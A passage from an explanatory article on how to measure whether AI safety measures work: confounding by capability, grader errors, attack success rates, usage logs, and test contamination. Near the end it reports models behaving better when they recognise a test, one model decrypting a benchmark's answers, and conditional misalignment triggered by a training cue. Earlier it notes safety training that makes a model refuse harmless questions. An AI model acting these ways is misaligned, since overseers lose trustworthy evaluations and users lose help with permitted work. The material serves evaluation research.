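For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 0.68 with each other. Ren and colleagues concluded that about half of the safety benchmarks largely measured capability. A company could raise its scores on those benchmarks by training a bigger model and then present the gain as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing.

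Whether existing models can be compared can depend on the metric. Calibration is how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy across chat models because its formula includes a term that shrinks as accuracy rises. A measure without that term had a correlation of 0.20. Ren and colleagues note that the Brier score may still work for comparing calibration methods on a single model, where accuracy stays about the same.

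These correlations describe models such as Llama 2 and Mixtral, and later studies find a less consistent relationship. *PropensityBench* (2025) reports only a weak correlation between a model's public leaderboard rating and its propensity for unsafe behaviour. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), a test about human rights in people's lives, compares newer models from the same company. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 points lower on avoiding harm. In the Gemini family, gains of about 0.6 points in capability came with gains of 0.05 and 0.11 points in avoiding harm.

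Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, ran tests of AI agents on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. They combined MMLU with GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, into a capability score. Its rank correlation was 0.60 with success on ordinary tasks, −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, and 0.08 with resisting jailbreaks. When they roughly doubled the number of models, the last two correlations became −0.16 and 0.34. Neither change is large enough to rule out chance, so the early figures were imprecise. The correlation between two of the safety tests was −0.64 with seven models and 0.02 with eighteen. A quarter of random groups of seven drawn from those eighteen gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

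Models with similar capability also differed widely in safety. On AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.78 for safety and Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.39. The two models have the same developer and the same number of parameters, and their GPQA scores were 47% and 50%. Something other than those three variables must have caused the difference in safety, and adjusting for all three would not reveal what it was.

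### What a capability correlation leaves open

Like data curation in the earlier example with 200 models, capability biases the comparison only if it affects the outcome and also differs between models with and without the safety measure. A correlation between capability and a safety score is evidence only about the first condition.

It can also be misleading about that condition, because capable models may have had more safety training. Consider another 200 models, again with invented numbers:

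| Capability | Safety training | Models | Harmful-output rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Yes | 75 | 8% |
| High | No | 25 | 16% |
| Low | Yes | 25 | 4% |
| Low | No | 75 | 12% |

Adjustment for capability is necessary here, even though capability is uncorrelated with the rate of harmful outputs. Highly capable models average 10%, and so do the others. High capability raises the rate by 4 points, but highly capable models also have safety training more often, which exactly offsets the increase. The raw rates are 7% with safety training and 13% without it, a difference of 6 points, while the true effect is 8 points in both capability groups.

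### Which measure of capability may one adjust for?

Timing matters. Pretraining compute is fixed before safety training begins, so adjusting for it can't remove any of the training's effect. The same is true of a base model's test scores. A score taken from the finished model is different, because safety training may have changed it:

base capability → safety training
base capability → finished capability
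safety training → finished capability
base capability → harmful outputs
safety training → harmful outputs

Finished capability is a collider in this graph, and adjusting for it opens the path safety training → finished capability ← base capability → harmful outputs. Suppose, using invented numbers, that safety training lowers a model's test score by 5 points and its harmful-output rate by 3 points, while every 10 points of base capability raise the harmful-output rate by 2 points. An analyst who matches finished models with a score of 60 compares safety-trained models that started at 65 with models without safety training that started at 60. The higher base capability adds 1 point to the safety-trained models' harmful-output rate, so the training appears to lower the rate by 2 points instead of 3. If finished capability also affects harmful outputs directly, it is also a mediator, and adjusting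 for it removes the part of the training's effect that passes through it.

Training for one purpose does change both capability and safety scores. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, fine-tuned four small chat models on harmless material such as school mathematics and science questions. Accuracy on the tasks rose in nearly every case. The share of harmful responses generally rose during the first two passes through the data and then fell. Some models trained on multiple-choice questions came to answer harmful requests with a single letter, and the grader flagged many of these responses as unsafe, so a loss of capability was counted as a loss of safety.

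The change in capability can be large. Zhao and colleagues' extra safety stage roughly doubled the general ability score of their smallest Qwen model, which has 1.7 billion parameters. Matching on that score would pair this model with one of between 4 and 8 billion parameters that had not had the extra stage. The error would be small here, because without the extra stage all three sizes gave unsafe responses at broadly similar rates. It would be much larger for a harm that only bigger models can cause.

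If the safety measure is a filter on the pretraining data, the base model's score also comes too late to adjust for, because the filter can affect it. The MMLU score was slightly lower with O'Brien and colleagues' strong filter, though the difference could be due to chance. An analyst studying a filter can safely adjust only for what the developer decided before pretraining, such as the planned compute.

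Outsiders often have only the finished model's score, because companies with proprietary models seldom let anyone else test the base model. Wang and colleagues also used finished models' scores, but to test whether a safety benchmark predicts other behaviour better than general knowledge alone does. They state that none of their results is causal.

### When every recent large model has safety training

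Even complete records wouldn't supply models that don't exist. König and colleagues point out that overlap at every level of the variables adjusted for is much more demanding than having some treated and some untreated models in the whole sample. In this invented example, all the recent large models have safety training:

| Models | Harmful-output rate with safety training | Harmful-output rate without it |
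|---|---|---|
| Older, small | 6% | 10% |
| Older, large | 9% | 13% |
| Recent, small | 3% | 7% |
| Recent, large | 6% | no such models |

The effect is 4 points in each of the first three rows. A regression with the same effect in every row would fill the empty cell with 10%. But the rate there could be 25%, perhaps because a recent large model without safety training would help with cyberattacks that no older or smaller model could plan. The effect would then be 19 points. Both values fit the table equally well, and the empty cell matters most to anyone building a large model now.

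Adjusting for developer and release date widens the gap, because a company tends to give all the models it releases at one time much the same safety training. Within a single company and month, there may be no models whose safety training differs enough to compare.

Researchers could compare models that had more safety training with models that had less, instead of some with none. Recent models differ in how much they received, but developers rarely publish the amount. Researchers could also compare published models that share a starting point. Developers of open-weight models often release a base model along with the chat version made from it, and the two have the same developer, pretraining data and pretraining compute. Comparing the two comes close to a controlled experiment on everything that happened after pretraining. That includes learning to follow instructions, so the difference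 isn't the effect of safety training alone. Ren and colleagues made this kind of comparison and found that calibration error was 11.5% higher on average in chat models than in base models.

Nakao and Takemoto studied fine-tuning on medical data by pairing 14 medical models with the general-purpose models they came from. They found no significant overall benefit for safety. Confounding by model size can't explain this, since the two models in each pair are the same size. But if a developer built a medical model from the base model, that model would also lack the safety training that went into the chat version. Comparing it with the chat version would then combine the effects of the medical fine-tuning and the missing safety training.

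### When users choose the model

Usage logs contain far more cases than any list of models. If two models are in service at the same time, each request can be a separate unit of comparison, with the same date and product for both models. But users choose which model handles each request. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* gives the example of readers who like concise summaries. They may choose a model known for brevity and also rate its summaries more favourably than other people would.

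In the notation used so far, let X be the model that handles the request, with or without the safety measure, and let M be its response. Write W for the context, meaning the prompt and anything else the model sees, and U for the traits of the user that nobody recorded. The graph is:

U → X and U → Y
W → X, W → M and W → Y
X → M → Y

The path X ← U → Y is open, and nobody can adjust for U. As before, the graph has no arrow from U to M as long as the model has no memory. It also has no arrow directly from X to Y, so the choice of model affects Y only through the response.

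The paper combines three sources of data. The first is a large log of ordinary use. The second is a small experiment that assigns models to requests at random and records how users score the responses. The third is a simulator, which runs any of the models on stored contexts to see what each would have written. Its main theorem is that the experiment and the simulator together identify the effect. If r(w, m) is the average score in the experiment for response m in context w, then

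E(Y | do(X = x), W = w) = Σₘ P(m | x, w) r(w, m)

The simulator provides P(m | x, w), the probability that model x writes response m, and the experiment provides the scores. Averaging over contexts gives each model's overall value, and the difference between two models' values is the effect of switching from one to the other.

The proof relies on the experiment assigning models to users at random, and on users' hidden traits not affecting what the models write. Among users with the same context, those who received a given response are therefore a fair sample of everyone with that context, and their average score is the one the formula needs. The simulator must also reproduce what the models would write, and must produce only responses that could have appeared in the experiment, since nobody would have scored any others. The contexts in the experiment must be typical of the population of interest.

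### Why more logs don't remove the bias

The people who received a given response in the logs are not a representative sample of users. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all users like concise summaries and would rate a certain short summary 0.9, while the other half would rate it 0.5. The average rating in the experiment is 0.7. In the logs, 80% of the people who received that summary chose the model because they like brevity, so the average is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82. Holding the text of the summary fixed doesn't help, because the error comes from who reads it. More log entries would make the estimate of 0.82 more precise without correcting this error.

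Logs can still help once the experiment has defined what to estimate, because an estimate of r from only a few dozen randomised scores is very noisy. Researchers may be able to use the logs to identify which features of a response tend to matter, or to make a rough prediction that they then correct with the experimental data. They can also pool the two datasets, choosing the weight by how well the result predicts held-out randomised scores. Each method reduces noise but introduces some bias.

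The researchers tried six methods on summaries of 48 news articles by 20 systems. They measured regret, the average quality lost by recommending a system that isn't the best one for the article, on a scale from 0 to 1. These are the results for one version of the quality score:

| Randomised scores | Log entries | Regret, experiment only | Regret, best method using logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2,000 | 0.0170 | 0.0128 |
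| 20 | 20,000 | 0.0140 | 0.0120 |
| 200 | 2,000 | 0.0121 | 0.0128 |
| 200 | 20,000 | 0.0118 | 0.0120 |

Logs helped when there were 20 randomised scores and made no real difference when there were 200. Even the gain with 20 scores is uncertain. The experiment-only method ignores the logs, so its improvement from 0.0170 to 0.0140 between the first two rows is presumably noise, and that change is almost as large as the gain from using logs.

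A second test used attempts by AI systems to fix software bugs. A method that used logs only to learn useful features was among the best when the score depended mostly on features such as a small, focused change, but methods that used the logged scores directly did better when more of the score depended on whether the fix worked.

The summaries and software fixes were real, but the researchers resampled them under their own rules to create the logs and the experiments. The results therefore don't show how strong the confounding is in a real product's logs.

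### If the score is harmfulness

Unlike a user's rating, a verdict of "harmful" may not depend on the user. If a grader sees only the context and the response and applies a fixed rule, there is no arrow from U to Y. The developer can then compare the models without a randomised experiment by running both on the same contexts and grading the responses, as in the replays by Williams and colleagues.

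Raw logs would still be misleading, because people with different aims ask for different things. Suppose both models comply with 20% of harmful requests, but the model without the safety measure has a reputation for refusing less. Harmful requests make up 5% of its traffic and 1% of the other model's. The harmful-output rates in the logs would then be 1% and 0.2%, a fivefold difference between models that comply at the same rate. The context W is the confounder here, and a replay removes the confounding.

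The arrow from U to Y returns if harm means what happens to people after the model responds. The same explanation of how two medicines interact could protect one reader and help another to poison someone. If people with bad intentions prefer the more permissive model, its responses will lead to more harm than the same responses would among average users. Comparing the logs would then make the safety measure look more effective than it is. Assigning models at random would fix this in principle, but the developer would still need to learn what users did with the answers, which it usually can't.

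Harmful outputs can also be too rare for a small experiment to capture. At a rate of 5 per 100,000 responses, an experiment with 800 responses would contain 0.04 harmful outputs on average, so it would almost certainly provide no example from which to learn what harm looks like. In the summarisation test, with experiments of 100 to 800 responses and 20,000 log entries, the typical error in a system's average score was between 0.02 and 0.16, depending on the method. Errors of that size are tolerable for ranking summaries, but they would obscure a fall in the harmful-output rate from 6% to 3%.

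The theorem also covers only single responses. Many harms build up over a long conversation, where the user's hidden traits affect their messages and, through them, the model's later responses. This adds the missing arrow from U to M. Stored contexts don't solve this, because the earlier answers in them may come from another model, as in the replays.

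## Can a change of prompts or grader produce a drop by itself?

The comparisons so far have mostly assumed that a team can observe the harmful-output rate Y. In practice, the team sees only the measured rate Y*, which depends on the test prompts and the grader as well as on the model. If the prompts or the grader change along with the safety measure, Y* can fall while Y stays the same. The safety measure can also change the kinds of mistakes the grader makes, and then Y* can fall without a change in Y even if the team keeps the same prompts and grader.

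### When the test changes with the model

Developers often revise their tests when they release a model. The release date then determines both whether a model has the safety measure and which test it faces. Leaving out everything else that changes with a release, the graph is:

release date → safety measure → harmful outputs → measured rate
release date → prompts → measured rate
release date → grader → measured rate

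This creates two backdoor paths between the measure and the measured rate:

safety measure ← release date → prompts → measured rate
safety measure ← release date → grader → measured rate

Holding the prompts and the grader fixed blocks both paths. This often isn't possible with published scores, because the old model was run only on the old test and the new model only on the new one. But the developer can make the comparison possible by running the old model on the new test.

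Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, from February 2026, and the card for Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash*, from September, both warn that their results are "not directly comparable" with those in earlier cards, because Google has refined its automated evaluations to reduce false positives and negatives and has updated its query sets. The reported changes between models are small enough for such revisions to matter. The February card lists changes of −0.33% for image-to-text safety and +0.11% for multilingual safety. If these are percentage points, a refined grader that wrongly flagged one fewer harmless response in every 300 would cause a change as large as the first.

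Using the same prompts for both models also makes the comparison more precise. The system card for OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant* compares it with the previous production model using an exact McNemar test, which uses only the prompts on which the two models got different verdicts. In an invented example, the old model alone fails 15 prompts and the new model alone fails 5. If the models were equally safe, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in 24.

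The same card merges the earlier "hate" and "harassment" tests into one. That doesn't affect the comparison within the card, but it could mislead a reader who compares the average over all categories between cards. If a model failed 20% of prompts on hate, 20% on harassment and 5% on gore (invented figures), its average would be 15% before the merger and 12.5% after it.

### What does a success rate estimate?

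In red teaming, people or programs attack a model to find out how it misbehaves. Red teams often report an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which they got a harmful response. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, treat this rate as an estimate of a probability that researchers need to define first, by specifying what counts as a harmful response, which requests are of interest, and the conditions of the attack, such as the model's settings. In practice, the grader stands in for the definition of a harmful response, and the prompt set stands in for the requests of interest.

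They give two conditions that together make success rates comparable. The first, conceptual coherence, is that comparing the two underlying probabilities would make sense even if we knew them exactly. A medical trial that compared three-year survival on the old treatment with two-year survival on the new one would fail this condition, however many patients it had. The second, measurement validity, is that each measured rate is a good estimate of the corresponding underlying probability.

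A change in how researchers count successes can break the first condition. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss a study that reported success rates of 89% and 31% for two attack methods on the same Llama 2 model. For the first method, the researchers had collected 392 responses to each request and used a scoring model to pick the one most likely to count as a success. For the second, they had collected only one response. If a single response has probability p of being harmful, the probability of at least one harmful response in K tries is

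1 − (1 − p)^K

With p = 0.01 and K = 392, this is 98%. So the same model would look almost perfectly safe on that request under one counting rule and almost certain to fail under the other.

Chouldechova and colleagues collected 49 responses to each of 100 requests at each of 49 sampling settings, to separate the effect of the counting rule from the effect of the settings. The settings included temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is. The success rate for single responses stayed at about 20% except at the highest temperatures. But the share of requests with at least one success in 49 tries rose with temperature, because more requests had a small chance of success instead of almost none.

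The average isn't enough to determine this, as two extreme cases with invented numbers show. If a model always complies with 20 requests out of 100 and never with the rest, its rate is 20% under either rule. If it has a one-in-five chance of complying with each request, its rate is still 20% for single responses but practically 100% for the best of 49.

In another experiment, they took 160 requests from an earlier study and sent each one, unaltered, to a Llama 2 chat model 50 times at a very high temperature. For 83% of the requests, at least one of the 50 responses counted as harmful. The earlier study had reported 31% for single responses from this model, though its grader was not identical.

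A developer could produce a large drop in the same way. Suppose a team used to collect ten responses per prompt and count the prompt as a failure if any of them was harmful, but now collects only one to save money. If each response has a 3% chance of being harmful (an invented figure), the measured failure rate falls from 26% to 3% with no change in the model. The ten-response rule may be better for judging what a persistent attacker could get, and the single-response rule for judging ordinary use, but their results aren't comparable.

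A single response is also an unreliable guide to how a model handles a prompt. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that models sometimes switched between refusing and complying when given the same prompt again. The mean flip rate was 7.8% at temperature 0, the most stable setting, and 19.4% at temperature 1. Testing each prompt once misclassified 7.6% of prompts. Over a large test, much of this noise averages out of the overall rate, but a team can't tell from one response per prompt which prompts the safety measure fixed. Testing at temperature 0 reduces the noise, but the measured rate may differ from the product's if the product runs at temperature 1.

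### Prompts that don't belong in the test

The prompt set can also poorly represent the requests of interest. The 160 requests in the earlier study cover 16 kinds of content that AI companies restrict, ten for each. One asks how creators of adult content manage their online presence. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that answering it wouldn't violate any reasonable reading of the companies' policies. Of the ten requests about political activities, they found one whose answer would clearly break OpenAI's policy, seven that were borderline and two that were clearly acceptable. Prompts like these help explain why the success rate without any attack was as high as 80–94% in some categories.

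Removing harmless prompts improves a test, but it also lowers the measured rate of harmful outputs. Suppose 20 of 100 prompts are harmless questions that the model always answers, and it complies with 8 of the other 80. The measured rate is 28%, and it falls to 10% after the team deletes the harmless prompts.

Keeping them causes a different problem. If safety training made this model refuse the 20 harmless questions and changed nothing else, the measured rate would fall from 28% to 8%. The training would have prevented no harm, even though the prompts and the grader were the same for both models.

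### The grader's two kinds of error

A grader can miss a harmful response or flag a harmless one. Its sensitivity is the share of harmful responses that it flags, and its specificity is the share of harmless responses that it passes. The measured rate is the sum of the harmful responses it catches and the harmless ones it wrongly flags, as a share of all responses:

measured rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

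If both error rates are the same for two models, the formula gives a simple relationship between their scores:

measured difference = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true difference

For example, with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, the multiplier is 0.85. A true fall from 6% to 3% then appears as a fall from 10.1% to 7.55%. The safety measure has halved the rate of harmful outputs, but the measured rate has fallen by only about a quarter. As long as the multiplier is positive, constant error rates can't create a difference or reverse a real one, except by chance.

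When harm is rare, even a small change in specificity matters a great deal. Suppose that 0.1% of responses are harmful and the grader has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.99. The measured rate is about 1.1%, and more than nine in ten flags are wrong. Raising the specificity to 0.995 cuts the measured rate to about 0.6%, although the model is as harmful as before. (All these figures are invented.)

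### When the safety measure changes the grader's errors

A developer can keep the prompts and the grader fixed and still get a false drop, because the safety measure may change how the model writes. The graph is then:

safety measure → harmful outputs → measured rate
safety measure → style of answers → measured rate

The second line starts with an arrow out of the measure, so it is not a backdoor path. It is a real effect of the measure on Y* that bypasses Y. Using the same test for both models doesn't block it.

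*Simple Sensitivity Analysis for Differential Measurement Error* (2018) makes the distinction precise. Let y be the true label of a response, y* the grader's verdict and x the presence or absence of the measure. The error is non-differential if

P(y* | x, y) = P(y* | y)

so that once we know whether a response is harmful, learning which model wrote it tells us nothing more about the verdict. Otherwise the error is differential. The condition can also hold within levels of other measured variables, such as the topic of the prompt.

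In this invented example, 10% of responses are harmful both before and after safety training. The new model writes in a milder tone, and the grader's sensitivity falls from 0.90 to 0.60 while its specificity rises from 0.95 to 0.98.

| Per 1,000 responses | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses | 100 | 100 |
| Harmful responses flagged | 90 | 60 |
| Harmless responses flagged | 45 | 18 |
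| Measured rate | 13.5% | 7.8% |

The measured rate falls by 42%, although the training has prevented no harmful responses. Checking the grader's overall accuracy would not reveal the problem, because it correctly grades 94.5% of the old model's responses and 94.2% of the new model's. In a similar example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems both have a true rate of 50% and the grader is 80% accurate on each, but the measured rates are 46% and 60%.

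Experiments confirm that style can affect graders in this way. In *Know Thy Judge* (2025), a language model rewrote responses in other styles, and people judged the rewritten versions almost the same way as the originals. But when the responses were rewritten in a storytelling style, three of the four automated graders caught a smaller share of the harmful ones, with drops of 24, 20 and 12 percentage points. The fourth wrongly flagged more harmless responses. Bullet points made all four graders slightly more accurate, so a team might reduce the problem by converting every response to bullet points before grading, provided the conversion doesn't alter the content.

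Grader errors can also make a safe style of response look unsafe. In a joint exercise with Anthropic, OpenAI (2025) tested both companies' models on 60 prohibited questions, each in about 20 variations. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored slightly below OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. After reading many of the apparent failures, OpenAI concluded that most of this gap came from grader errors. The grader often marked a response as harmful when the model redirected the request instead of refusing bluntly, and this happened more often with the Claude models. For example, when a landlord asked what to tell prospective tenants to conceal discrimination, the grader passed Sonnet 4, which refused, but failed Opus 4, which listed lawful criteria for screening tenants.

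Training also changed the form of the responses in Vishnubhotla and colleagues' study, where a grader flagged single-letter answers as unsafe. If a developer trains its model to redirect requests like the landlord's, the same kind of grader could flag more of its outputs as harmful.

### What does using the same test involve?

*Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends that outside evaluators always use the same scoring criteria and graders when comparing models. It allows more freedom in the prompts and settings, because a prompt that works poorly with one model may hide what that model can do. The document is mainly about capability tests and excludes safeguard testing, but the distinction is useful for safety too. A team should use the same settings for both models to isolate the effect of safety training. If it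 wants to compare two products instead, it should use each product's own settings, and the result will include their effect.

Keeping the grader fixed includes keeping its instructions fixed. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) reworded graders' instructions without changing their meaning and measured how many verdicts changed. The pooled result ranged from about zero for two of OpenAI's models to 7.6% for Gemini-Flash. Some graders also changed up to 6.8% of their verdicts between runs with identical instructions at temperature 0. Changes in opposite directions partly cancel out, so the measured rate of harmful outputs may change by less than these percentages.

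A developer that has stored the old model's responses can regrade them with the new grader. To compare the models on new prompts, it needs access to the old model itself. Chouldechova and colleagues note that such problems are often impossible to fix afterwards unless researchers have kept very detailed records, and they had to run new experiments for their own case study.

A fixed set of prompts may also become too easy or end up in training data, so it will eventually need replacing. The developer can switch to a new set without losing the comparison by running both models on the old and new sets for one release.

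### Human grading of a random sample

A grader may make more errors on one model's responses than on the other's, and work on the prompts won't reveal this. To detect it, people have to judge a random sample of responses from each model without knowing which model wrote them. The samples should include responses that the grader passed, since any harm it missed would be among them.

Checking only the flagged responses can fail to remove a false drop. In the invented example, 90 of the old model's 135 flags are correct, as are 60 of the new model's 78. Multiplying each measured rate by the share of correct flags gives 9% and 6%. This removes the false alarms but doesn't add the harmful responses the grader missed, so the training still seems to have cut harm by a third when it had no effect.

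*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared the verdicts of four automated graders with 6,642 human labels of four open-weight models' responses to harmful requests. On unaltered requests, one grader was 45% accurate for Llama-3.1-8B and 58% for a larger Gemma model. To save money, the researchers labelled only responses that another automated grader had flagged, and they balanced harmful and harmless cases for this analysis. The figures therefore describe difficult cases, and the graders' accuracy on all responses could be much higher.

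Several automated graders are not a reliable substitute for human labels. In the same study, the graders sometimes agreed almost unanimously on a type of request and were still mostly wrong. Keeping only the 41 types they graded most accurately raised their average accuracy to 70%. But restricting a test this way changes which harms it covers, so a safety measure could look effective just because it handles the remaining harms well.

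Human labels also depend on how "harmful" is defined. The labellers in that study judged whether the model had tried to comply, so instructions that would fail in practice could still count as harmful. A team that wants to measure actual damage would need different labels. Even with blinding, an experienced labeller might recognise a model by its style.

When harmful responses are rare, even a fairly large random sample may contain none, so estimating their rate this way takes a lot of labeling. The team can instead label every flagged response and a random sample of the others, then weight each labeled response by one divided by its chance of selection. But if the team labels only one in 1,000 of the unflagged responses, each harmful response in that sample counts as 1,000, which makes the estimate very noisy.

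### Correcting the measured rate

Once a team has estimated the grader's sensitivity and specificity from human labels, it can solve the earlier formula for the true rate:

true rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Epidemiologists have used this correction since Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) apply it to AI graders. In the invented example, it gives the correct rate for both models:

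- old model: (0.135 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 10%
- new model: (0.078 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.60 + 0.98 − 1) = 10%

The correction needs separate error rates for each model. If the team estimated them only on the old model's responses and used them for both, it would get (0.078 + 0.95 − 1) / 0.85 = 3.3% for the new model. The apparent drop would then be 6.7 percentage points, which is worse than the 5.7 points without any correction.

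Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found the same problem in real data. The outcome was accuracy on biology questions with known answers, so Fiedler could check each estimate against the truth. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. With Mistral Large as the grader, the estimates of that difference were:

| Method | Estimated difference, in percentage points | 95% interval |
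|---|---|---|
| No correction | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Same error rates for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++ | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Using one set of error rates for both models made the wrong answer larger and still gave an interval that excluded zero. Separate rates removed most of the bias, but the interval was too wide to be useful. It was wide because the correction divides by Youden's J (sensitivity + specificity − 1), which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one whose verdicts carry no information. J was only 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen, and dividing by such small numbers greatly magnifies any error in the estimates.

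PPI++, the last method in the table, starts from the human labels and uses the grader only to adjust them:

estimate = human rate in the sample + λ × (grader's rate on all responses − grader's rate in the sample)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that people find 10% of a sample harmful, while the grader flags 12% of that sample and 13.5% of all responses. The sample seems to contain slightly less harm than the full set, so with λ = 2/3 the estimate rises by two-thirds of the 1.5-point gap, to 11%. PPI++ chooses λ to make the estimate as precise as possible. If the grader is poor, λ is close to zero and the estimate relies almost entirely on the human labels. The method also needs a labelled sample from each model. It was the only method in the table that got the direction right, but it overestimated the difference, and its interval did not include the true value.

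Fiedler recommends reporting the sensitivity, specificity and J for each model, with an interval for the difference in J. An interval that excludes zero is a warning against using the same error rates to correct both models' results. Shared error rates can still mislead when the interval includes zero. On mathematics questions, the intervals included zero for both graders tested and the two models were practically tied, yet correcting with shared error rates still showed a clear lead for one of them.

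A grader's sensitivity gets harder to estimate as a model gets safer, because only harmful responses provide information about it. If 3% of responses are harmful, a random sample of 1,000 contains about 30 of them. An estimate of 0.60 from 30 cases has a standard error of about 0.09, which is too large to reliably distinguish a grader that catches half of the harmful responses from one that catches three quarters.

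## What if the model has learned the test?

Even a perfect grader can judge only the responses a model gives during a test. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) explains that when the company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model scored better on tests someone built. A model can score better without becoming safer in use if it has learned that particular test, or if it recognises tests and behaves better in them.

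With the same prompts for both models and a perfect grader, the graph is:

safety training → harmful outputs → measured rate
safety training → familiarity with the test → measured rate
safety training → evaluation awareness → measured rate

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is in a test, whether or not it says so. Like a change in writing style that misleads a grader, the last two routes are real effects of the safety measure (X), so neither adjusting for confounders nor randomisation removes them. A controlled pair of training runs, repeated with many seeds, correctly identifies

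E(Y* | do(X = 1)) − E(Y* | do(X = 0))

but this is the effect on the measured rate (Y*), and the developer wants the effect on the harmful-output rate in real use (Y). Familiarity and awareness can lower Y* and leave Y where it was. Human graders wouldn't notice anything wrong, because the responses in the test really are less harmful.

### Exposure to the test

A model becomes familiar with a test if its training data contain the test's questions and answers, or something very similar. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues dealt with a looser kind of familiarity, practice on the type of task in the test, by giving every model the same practice. This doesn't work well for safety, because practice at refusing harmful requests is itself safety training. A team that gave this practice to the model without the measure would no longer have an untreated model to compare with.

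Researchers have since run experiments that control exposure to individual test questions. *LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) cites work by Schaeffer and colleagues, who varied the number of copies of a test in the training data and found that the effect of exposure depended on that number. Singh's experiment compares each question's score with and without exposure.

The questions are small database and Python tasks in 2,048 groups. In each task, the model chooses one of four values to complete a program. The correct value depends on an arbitrary link between a code and a value, so nobody can work it out from the task. Singh trained two versions of each model on equal amounts of data, teaching each version the links for a different half of the groups. Every task therefore has a score from a version that had seen the answer and one from a similar version that had not. The experiment produced 589,824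 responses.

| Model and type of task | Accuracy without exposure | Accuracy with exposure | Gain, in points | Gain after rewording | Gain after renaming the data fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, database | 24.83% | 28.05% | 3.22 | 3.21 | 3.28 |
| Mistral 7B, Python | 24.65% | 31.85% | 7.20 | 7.50 | 2.80 |
| Gemma 4 31B, database | 25.01% | 35.67% | 10.66 | 10.31 | 5.60 |
| Gemma 4 31B, Python | 24.98% | 29.24% | 4.26 | 4.09 | 4.51 |

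Without exposure, the models did no better than guessing. Because these are capability tests and the training repeated each record 32 times, we can't use the size of the gains to estimate how much exposure changes a safety score. Singh also trained each version only once, so the error bars don't include variation between seeds.

The gains after rewording matter most for safety testing. Because the links are arbitrary, general skill with databases or Python couldn't have produced these gains. The models had memorised something that still worked when the question looked different. So a safety team that rewords its old prompts and still finds a low rate of harmful outputs hasn't ruled out memorisation, and needs prompts with new content to do so.

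A developer could copy Singh's design by putting a random half of its test prompts into the safety training and keeping the other half out. If the harmful-output rate fell from 10% to 2% on the prompts in the training data and from 10% to 7% on the others (invented figures), three points of the drop would carry over to unseen prompts of the same kind, and the other five would come from exposure. A second run with the halves swapped would check that neither half was easier. The same people wrote both halves in the same style, so even the three points may not fully carry over to real requests.

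A model with web access can also find the answers while taking the test. BrowseComp measures how well models find obscure information online, and its answers have leaked into papers, blog posts and code repositories. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases where the model identified the test and decrypted its answers.

### Good behaviour only under test conditions

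A model that has never seen a test can also pass it and then misbehave in situations that the test leaves out. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, studied this with emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, starts to misbehave in unrelated conversations. They tested three remedies:

- mixing the bad examples with harmless ones;
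- training on harmless examples afterwards;
- inoculation prompting, which adds an instruction to the training examples so that the bad behaviour looks like what the user or developer wanted.

They then asked the models open questions, such as how to make a quick buck, with and without a cue from the training data. For the models trained on insecure code, the cue was an instruction to give the answer as a piece of Python text.

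| Remedy | Model | Misaligned answers without the cue | Misaligned answers with the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing, 20% insecure code | GPT-4o | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| Mixing, 20% insecure code | GPT-4.1 | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 10,000 harmless examples afterwards | GPT-4o | near zero | 0.41% |
| Inoculation prompting | GPT-4.1 | 6% | 13% |

The last row comes from a different dataset, which taught the model to answer as Hitler would, and the cue was the instruction used in training. Without inoculation, 11% of answers were misaligned. Inoculation would therefore appear to nearly halve the rate on a standard test, but to make no improvement on a test containing the training instruction. Instructions that only resembled the original sometimes brought the persona back too, as did some with the opposite meaning.

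Training on harmless examples afterwards left little misbehaviour, but it was still about ten times as common with the cue as without it. Dubiński and colleagues note that all three remedies may be worth using, since they often remove the misbehaviour in ordinary conversations and reduce it when the cue is present. The experiments were small and artificial.

These models can behave better in a test without recognising it, because the test prompts lack the cue. How much this matters depends on how common the cue is in real use. If 1% of requests contained it, GPT-4o's rate of 22.3% on those requests would add about 0.2 percentage points to the overall rate. The increase could be far larger in a coding assistant, where people constantly ask for answers in a code format.

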